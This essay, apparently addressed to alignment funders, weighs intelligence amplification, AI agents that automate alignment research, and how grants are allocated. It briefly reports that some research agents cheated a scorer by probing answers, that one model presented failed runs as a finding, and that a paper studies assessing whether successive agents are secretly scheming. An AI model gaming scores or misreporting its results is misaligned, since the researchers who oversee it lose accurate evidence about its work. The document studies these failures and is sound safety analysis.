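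Alignment might benefit less from higher human intelligence, because a newcomer has to understand why many earlier approaches failed before trying a new one, which makes the work harder to divide among many people. Regulation might benefit least, because it depends on explaining the danger to politicians and the public, and greater intelligence doesn't speed that up much.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) gives several reasons to expect that raising human intelligence would have a good effect overall. One is a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. *HIA and X-risk part 2* partly rebuts this by noting that society has adapted to the present level and that a rapid change in either direction could disrupt it. A better argument is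 that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, as healing a patient with a knife takes far more knowledge than cutting one open. Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter developers would see the danger and stop, but admits that very clever people can deceive themselves and that people keep joining AI companies despite many warnings.

The timing strengthens this objection to amplification. Without a pause, AGI will probably arrive before the children grow up, and they will make little difference either way. During a long pause, they could solve alignment, but a few of them could also find a way to build AGI without a large data centre. Funders of amplification therefore have an extra reason to care how governments would enforce a pause.

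### Side effects, inequality and coercion

Choosing among a couple's embryos doesn't change any DNA, so the main genetic worry is that variants linked to high test scores might also raise the risk of some illness. Parents can also select for health, but giving equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated health score reduces the IQ gain from ten embryos from 7.1 points to 5.0. Editing adds the risk of accidental damage, and a child grown from a cell with the wrong epigenetic marks might have problems that doctors discover only years later. The child can't consent to any of this. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also give such a child unusually good genes for physical and mental health, which would be some compensation for the lack of consent.

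The social objections apply even if the technology is safe. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, objects to a company that lets parents pick the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. Supporters can answer that the worst eugenic programmes were compulsory, while these parents choose for themselves. But Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. If most other parents select embryos, those who would rather not may feel that they have to.

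In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Benson-Tilsen thinks society would be right to insist on equal access once the expensive early development is over, and that restricting amplification to people of good character is neither practical nor ethical. Yudkowsky and Soares envision something closer to a chosen team of visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution, though they acknowledge that such a group might seize power. Open access makes that less likely, but it also removes any control over who gets the ability and how they use it.

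A donor who pays for amplification to solve alignment also can't decide what the children will work on, and they may well prefer another field. Benson-Tilsen worries about parents who would enlist a child in their own cause. A child who grows up knowing that strangers expect her to save the world is also under pressure that consent forms don't address.

### Whether IQ is the right thing to raise

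Amplification can only target what researchers can measure, which in practice means IQ. Agarwal and Gaule's results suggest that test scores predict output in mathematics, but alignment may depend more on other traits, such as patience, humility about one's own ideas, and the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares higher IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

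A commenter on the same post points out that at least a million people probably have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI, and concludes that intelligence has little to do with strategic judgement. This is weak evidence, because most of those people have other jobs, and some may have considered the arguments and disagreed. Benson-Tilsen replies that if the commenter is right, it becomes more important to influence other traits too, perhaps through good parenting. If enough people have very high intelligence, a few of them should also have the other qualities by chance.

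Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on more intelligent people being better at telling when their own ideas are wrong. A funder could test this now, without any biological research, by giving a few hundred volunteers a reasoning test, then asking each of them to propose a solution to an open alignment question and estimate the chance that an expert will find a fatal flaw in it. If the highest scorers are no better than everyone else at predicting their own failures, it becomes much less likely that raising IQ would produce researchers who get alignment right the first time.

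## AI systems that do alignment research

AI agents already run alignment experiments, and a small team of them can test more than a hundred ideas in two days. If they do this well, a funder who thinks the field is short of reasoning ability can buy more of it now, whereas a child born from an embryo chosen in early 2027 wouldn't finish a doctorate until the 2050s.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score. Success on these tasks may not carry over to alignment problems where researchers disagree about what a good answer looks like.

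### Two plans from 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it to work out how to align smarter AI systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

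In 2022, Leike called this goal a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that building a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. So if people can build a safe superintelligence on their own, they can also build the researcher, which would speed up the remaining work. If they can't, they might still be able to build the researcher and reach a safe superintelligence with its help.

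*Cyborgism*, which Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus posted on LessWrong in February 2023, argued for keeping a human in charge of the thinking. Kees and janus worried that making language models more autonomous would also make them more dangerous. In their proposal, a researcher has a model continue a half-formed thought in many ways, picks the promising continuations, and branches again from there.

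Under the superalignment plan, agents would need less and less human direction, while proponents of cyborgism see that direction as the most valuable part of the work. Researchers have since tested how much human direction helps, at least on tasks with clear scores.

### How the loop works

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) used teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked on one alignment failure at a time.

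1. Four other agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each method.
2. Each research agent reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few possible methods, and writes a short paper proposing its favourite. The system freezes the paper before the experiment runs, so the agent can't make up a justification afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running Claude, reads the code. It rejects any method that breaks the rules or doesn't match the paper.
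4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that AI training uses.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, with the code, where all five agents can read it.
6. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

This continues for 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

### Learning from a weak teacher

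Leike is one of the researchers behind the first large test of such a system, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their task is a small version of a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model judges which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and makes many mistakes. A stronger model then learns from those judgements. The score is the share of the gap between them that a training method recovers:

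score = (result − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. At $150 an hour, two people working eight-hour days for seven days would cost $16,800, so the agents scored much higher for about the same cost.

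The comparison favors the agents because the two researchers only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct one. The researchers disqualified the cheating they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

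A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, which was still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. That was only one method, but a funder shouldn't count a high score on a small model as progress until someone has repeated it on a large one.

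### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The ten model failures in the August study include sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), lying under pressure and revealing private information. The agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. The study combined the improvements with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

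For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check for side effects because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding GPUs. One researcher would earn $1,200 for eight hours.

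The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and according to the study, this wasn't a direct comparison. They also had only about four attempts per failure, while the agents had about 150. If the quality of both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of four would be about 1.0 standard deviation above average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. So the agents could win easily even if their ideas were no better on average than the researchers'. Anthropic similarly suggests that the sheer number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste.

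The study also tested a setup closer to how an AI company would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the audit covered just the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, and a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

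Anthropic and its collaborators ran both experiments, and Anthropic sells the models they tested. But they published the code for both, so outsiders can repeat the experiments.

### How much human direction helped

The newsletter Import AI (2026) wrote that setting the research direction was the only meaningful role left for a human in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The August study tested a version of that role. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human researcher's idea and had to try it faithfully before improving it or moving on. In another 30, the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

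This suggests that when a task has a clear score, an expert's opening suggestion helps very little. Agents that can try 150 methods soon find out which ones work, and a bad start delays them by a few hours at most. So a funder shouldn't pay senior researchers to come up with starting ideas for these runs.

But the agents relied heavily on human work. Both groups read the same research literature. People chose the failures, checked that each benchmark measured the right thing, and wrote the rules. If any of that had been wrong, the agents would have spent two days improving their scores on the wrong measure.

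In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some direction helped. They gave each of the nine agents a different vague hint, such as to try reweighting the data, and the agents scored four times as high as the humans. Without the hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times as high. The hints seem to have worked by leading the agents to pursue different ideas, and it doesn't take an expert to write them. More detailed instructions made the agents do worse, both when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

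The agents also needed to share their findings well. In the August study's work on sycophancy, they fixed 23.3% of the problem when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Removing the literature survey cut the share fixed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes mean little. Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when each agent could browse a local copy of everyone's findings. With keyword search, agents missed results they didn't know to look for.

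The superalignment plan therefore looks better than cyborgism on tasks with clear scores, but human direction still seems valuable on other tasks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Humans also have that job in the August study.

People who direct the work themselves also benefit from better models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

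### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste, the ability to choose the next experiment and draw the right conclusion from it. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments, so a model can't make up for poor choices by programming well. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

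Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as they did in 40. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

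Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 of their other experiments, but found only known methods that the models had tuned, combined or modified. The experts didn't invent anything either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. A clearer weakness is that the models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

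On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, so the models had to invent their own ways to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts always had the score. Still, this version is much closer to most alignment research than the original tasks are.

None of this tests whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on, and the closest evidence is weaker. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time, so the answers are partly a matter of opinion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what people published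 in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison is imperfect because it penalises a model for a good idea that nobody has tried yet.

### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. Its staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. The six included the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

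*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives more detail about a round of tests from a month earlier, in which the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models' abilities.

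An experienced researcher would probably notice this, but only after spending time on the write-up. A score of 65% doesn't mean AI saves 65% of a researcher's time, because the missing part may be the hardest. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, which fits the results from TasteVal.

### Open problems in mathematics and physics

Despite these weaknesses, AI has solved some very hard theoretical problems. DeepTech describes an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions other long-open mathematical problems that the model helped to solve, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two long-open problems in theoretical physics.

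People worked alongside the AI in some of these cases, so the results don't show what it could have done alone. Even so, the intelligence view no longer fits problems that somebody can state exactly and whose solutions a computer or specialist can check.

Much of alignment theory hasn't reached that point. An AI system today could plausibly prove that Wentworth's two definitions of abstraction are equivalent, but someone would first have to write down both definitions and suspect that they were related. There is much less evidence that AI can do this part well.

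### Which alignment tasks AI can already do

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, they check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they can repeat an experiment, test a prediction or check a proof. In conceptual research, they can only think about the argument, and people have been much worse at reaching agreement that way. The table divides his categories a little further.

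| Task | Example | How to check the result | Does AI relieve the shortage of reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | Making a model less sycophantic on public benchmarks | Automatically, within minutes or hours | Yes, though gains on small models may not carry over |
| Proving a stated theorem | Showing that two exact definitions are equivalent | A proof checker or a specialist | Probably, for many problems that somebody can state exactly |
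| Running and interpreting an experiment | Finding out what a network has learned | Other researchers repeat it and look for mistakes | Partly, since AI can do the coding and choose many of the experiments |
| Designing a measure | Building a test for a failure that has no benchmark | People judge whether it measures the right thing | A little, because people still provide most of the good ideas |
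| Conceptual research | Deciding what it would mean for a superintelligent system to be safe | Argument alone | There is no good evidence that it does |

The last row includes some of the most important work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which each generation of agents helps estimate the chance that the next one is secretly working against its developers. No benchmark contains the right answer, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

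A funder can use the table before making a grant. If a computer could score the proposed work, it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars on agents before paying a person for a year. If the applicant instead wants to turn a vague worry into something a computer can score, the grant may be worth more than it used to be, because agents can start on the problem once the measure exists.

AI companies benefit from the same kind of help. Carlsmith notes that research on making AI more capable has many tasks with a clear metric to improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up that work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the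 current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Even so, automation may not give alignment research any more time to catch up.

The model of search and absorption shows how much the unscored work matters. In the earlier example, one researcher needed 150 months for five results, spending 24 months finding each one and 6 absorbing it. If agents cut every search to one month, the total falls to 35 months. If one of the five is a conceptual problem that agents can't help with, the total is 58 months, including 30 for that problem.

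## What AI research assistants leave scarce

The estimate that agents could cut the time for five results from 150 months to 35 assumes that every result the agents announce is right, or that somebody can quickly tell which ones are. Checking adds little time when a researcher produces one result every two years, but it adds a lot when agents produce new candidates every day.

Suppose one in ten of the agents' plausible results is right, and experts need three weeks to check each one. Finding a right one will then take ten checks on average, or about seven months. Even if AI also cuts absorption from 6 months to 2, five results will take 5 × (1 month of search + 7 of checking + 2 of absorption) = 50 months, including 35 of checking. Halving the search time again would save two and a half months, while raising the share of right results to one in five would save more than 17.

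Checking may therefore be a third limit, alongside search and absorption. It is quick when a computer can score a benchmark or verify a proof, but much slower, and may not work at all, when the question is whether the next AI system is safe to use.

### How a safety assessment can mislead without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers then at the UK's AI Security Institute, looks at what could go wrong when each generation of agents helps to judge the next. Researchers first confirm that the current agents aren't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). People and agents then combine their evidence about the next generation into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that it is scheming. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

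Nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to use indirect measures, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model. They then have to judge how much these reveal about how the AI would behave in real use. Scientists often get such judgements wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea only after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay did little harm, but an alignment team with a mistaken theory might deploy a dangerous system before anyone ran an experiment that exposed the mistake.

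AI's errors may also be harder to spot than a human colleague's. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents can make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a secret test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Later agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

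People can combine papers badly even if each paper is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that would be half as likely if the agent were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption about how such agents work, and would look just as reassuring for a schemer, the chance of scheming falls only to about 1.3%, roughly 50 times as high. Thousands more papers with the same assumption couldn't bring it below 1.2%. AI research assistants that share training data and a design are especially likely to share assumptions.

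This is a convincing account of how an assessment could fail, but it includes no estimate of how often one would. Human research has the same weaknesses, and the claim that they will be worse in AI research rests mostly on reasoning rather than measured error rates. The paper suggests a way to measure them, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would also give a rough idea of how long checking takes.

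### Carlsmith's reasons for hope

Carlsmith categorizes research by how people can evaluate it, not by how much insight it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future count as conceptual research because people can evaluate them only by argument.

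Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating everything else. People have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, and companies that want to automate those fields have strong reasons to solve the same evaluation problems. Alignment researchers also have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, because they can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. A reader objected that experiments also depend on unstated assumptions, which only conceptual work catches. Carlsmith replied that the same is true of biology and physics, where people have coped.

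Carlsmith hopes that AI agents can help conceptual research indirectly, by running huge numbers of experiments to find out when an AI's work deserves trust. People can evaluate work by examining it or the process that produced it. A detective, for example, believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so consistent, but the detail would prove nothing if the suspect were superintelligent. To test when trust is warranted, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the right answers. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

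*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Researchers can't confirm that an AI's success on an easier task has carried over to the real one if they can't tell how well it did on the real one. Methods such as debate can break a hard question into smaller ones, but a safety assessment then has to combine the answers, which are probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method is good at that.

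Carlsmith's tests still seem well worth funding, because they could rule methods out. If physicists can't use a method of working with AI to find an answer in string theory that specialists already know, there is little reason to trust that method in alignment. Success would be weaker evidence about whether the method works in alignment. Carlsmith also wants AIs to do only human-level research at first, which people may be able to judge even if they could never judge a superintelligence's research.

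### Theory as a second filter

Resolution hopes to catch false progress by alternating between theory and experiment. Researchers use a theory to explain past experiments and predict new ones, so a claim has to hold up both mathematically and experimentally.

An invented example shows how much filtering claims could help. Agents put forward 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and each of two filters passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After the first filter, 90 true claims and 180 false ones remain, so a third of the survivors are true. After the second, 81 true claims and 36 false ones remain, so 69% are true. But if one false claim in ten contains a mistake that neither filter can detect, about 122 false claims pass both filters, and only about 40% of the survivors are true.

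A badly chosen definition is one such mistake. If researchers define honesty too narrowly, they can prove a correct theorem about the narrow version and confirm it with an experiment that measures the same thing. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models have less of the judgement this takes than the best human researchers. It also admits that automation may not work in time. Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write the May paper, so Resolution's view isn't an independent reply to it.

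### More papers than people can read

When AI makes research easy to produce, conveying the results to people also becomes a new problem. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* made about 150 attempts to mitigate each of ten failures. If each write-up took 15 minutes to skim, reading them all would take 375 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. Readers can instead use the scores to find the few worth reading, but conceptual work has no scores to sort by.

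arXiv, the largest server for research papers that haven't yet been through peer review, shows what happens when output outgrows the people who check it. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

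Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

The cap hasn't reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. Avasthi (2026) objects to the very idea of a cap, because it makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on how much time volunteers have. The cap is certainly crude, since it restricts authors regardless of how good their papers are.

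arXiv covers many sciences, and its moderators do only a light check, so these figures don't measure how long alignment researchers take to absorb a result. But if volunteers struggle to decide whether a paper is fit to post, the much slower job of deciding whether it is right will be harder still to scale up.

AI can take on some of the reading. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new pieces, then scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save people a lot of time, but a high score wouldn't show that the conclusions were true, because a condensed version of a shared mistake would score just as well. A commenter on the paper prefers tools that point out shared assumptions, have other agents repeat the work, or pair each agent with a "falsifier" that tries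 to refute it. These tools do address the problem of shared mistakes, but the commenter hasn't yet found them good enough to replace ordinary ways of working with agents.

### Are institutions the real limit?

If *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* is right that institutional capacity is the main limit on automated alignment research, a better model won't help much until people build the organisations to use it.

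arXiv fits this account well. AI made papers quicker to write, but it didn't supply more moderators. The same could happen in alignment. Suppose an AI company needs nine months to hire independent reviewers, give them secure access to its models and agree on what evidence would stop a release. If most alignment work happens in a critical period of 12 months, the reviewers will be ready for the last three. If the period is six months, they will miss it. A company that wants them has to start before the models are good enough to need them.

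But the paper's title overstates the case. On tasks with clear scores, better models speed up research without institutional change. METR's participants worked nearly twice as fast with a newer model, and nobody had to reorganise first. Some barriers that look institutional are also shortages of ability. If a company hires 50 more reviewers but none of them can tell whether an argument about superintelligence is sound, they will mostly produce more opinions. Institutions probably matter most for work that people know how to check but haven't arranged to check.

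### Which shortage AI relieves

AI relieves much of the shortage of reasoning ability on problems that are stated exactly and have checkable answers. It has also begun to relieve the shortage of research taste, since the best models now choose experiments efficiently on tasks with a score. It helps people much less in deciding which problem to work on, or what a vague word like "deceptive" should mean in a test.

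*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) made a similar argument in March. Researchers on three of the five agendas on Africa's own team said explicitly that they hadn't found the right precise questions. Africa expected AI to help find them by suggesting possibilities, perhaps doubling the pace, but not to replace human judgement within 18 months. Parts of the forecast already look too cautious. Africa thought mathematical work might lag 6 to 12 months behind machine-learning experiments, but by the autumn AI was helping to prove famous conjectures. Africa also admitted that there was little evidence about how well AI can turn vague worries into precise questions, so this part of the forecast could change quickly too.

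AI makes existing work easier to find and explain, though few people have tested this in alignment. It also gives each researcher far more to absorb. Someone who used to wait months for a colleague's explanation may now have 50 clear ones, so their difficulty shifts from understanding the work to checking which two explanations to trust.

Checking well takes tacit knowledge, which newcomers have usually picked up from mentors and years of running experiments. Africa concludes that the field should stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and instead invest in researchers with good taste. That makes sense for the next year or two. After that, the field may run short of people with taste, because the junior jobs where they used to acquire it will have gone to agents. Funders could keep some of those jobs but change the work, by paying newcomers to look for mistakes in agents' results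 and having a mentor go over the mistakes they missed.

Decisions stay with people for a different reason. In the example of the ten papers, the chance that the next agent was scheming was estimated at 1.3%. Agents might narrow that estimate with evidence that doesn't share the doubtful assumption, but no experiment can show whether 1.3% is low enough to go ahead. The company that built the agent has an interest in the answer, so somebody else should probably have a say.

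## Where funders' money has gone, and why

Funders seldom describe a grant by the bottleneck it relieves, so it is hard to tell how far they already follow Africa's advice to invest in research taste. They usually talk about talent, capacity or rigour, each of which can mean several things.

### A rule for sorting grants

A grant's category depends on what the grantee will spend the money on, not on what the funder hopes to achieve. A grant counts as transmission if at least two thirds of it pays for teaching, mentoring, explaining, shared tools or bringing researchers together. It counts as intelligence if at least two thirds pays for finding exceptional problem-solvers, raising people's ability or having AI do research. If neither kind of spending reaches two thirds alone but the two together do, it counts as both. All other grants count as neither, including those for policy, security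 and research by people already in the field.

Recruitment is harder to classify. It counts as spending on intelligence only when a programme selects for exceptional ability. A programme that brings in hundreds of newcomers and trains them counts as spending on transmission.

Few grantees publish a budget, so applying the rule requires some guesswork. Four grants from Coefficient Giving show how it works.

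Kairos (2026) announced $50 million in funding for two years. It runs the mentoring programme SPAR, supports university groups and holds workshops. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. The funding mostly supports transmission, although Kairos believes that a few people matter far more than the rest, and pays most attention to roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants. Wentworth, who blames university clubs for weak recruitment, would probably not consider a grant that expands them a search for genius.

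BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, received $25.6 million in three-year funding in 2025, which also counts as transmission. Tsimerman's institute received $10 million to bring in mathematicians whom the field would otherwise lack. That funding counts as intelligence, even though the institute will also teach them.

Resolution counts as both. Its base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans to spend the money on top researchers who work closely together and on computing for AI-assisted research. But many of its staff already worked on alignment, so someone could reasonably count much of the grant as funding for direct research.

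Two other large grants fit neither category. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad goals, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

### Grants before 2025

Several early grants were bets on exceptional people. Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 in 2016 and, in 2017, $3.75 million over three years. It also supported SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students. Under the rule, SPARC counts as spending on intelligence and MIRI as direct research, though many of MIRI's donors probably gave because they thought hardly anyone else could do the work.

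Training researchers soon became more important. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the organisation mainly funded talent pipelines and young research centres at first, because the field was so small. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows.

Other funders started small. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show its rounds growing from $2 million in 2019 to $18 million in 2022.

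Meanwhile, attention shifted away from theory. *A genealogy of AI safety* classifies events in the field's history and finds that the share concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Recorded funding for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but most of it doesn't count as funding for either reasoning ability or shared understanding.

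### Who gave what in 2025 and 2026

The figures below come from the most complete list, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November. Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public. "Estimate" marks Manifund's own guesses and projections, and "target" marks a sum the funder said it planned or expected to give. The last column applies the sorting rule as far as the published information allows.

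| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (target) | All four kinds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Neither: biological and cyber defence, model safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (target) | Mostly not itemised |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Up to $100M (target) | Mostly neither: misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
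| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100M (target) | Mostly neither: policy and safety capacity in Asia and Europe |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Mostly neither |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (target) | Not yet published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Mostly not itemised |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | Neither: academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | $11M (estimate) | Mostly transmission: career changes and small projects |
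| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $10M (estimate) | Individuals and young organisations |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M (estimate) | Small projects of all kinds |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M (estimate) | Small projects of all kinds |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but both totals are too high because some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

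Even so, Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The donors are also less independent than the list suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also gave $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026, Tallinn gave the rest, and both men are funding Lightcone Commons. A mistaken belief held by one or two donors could therefore affect most of the field.

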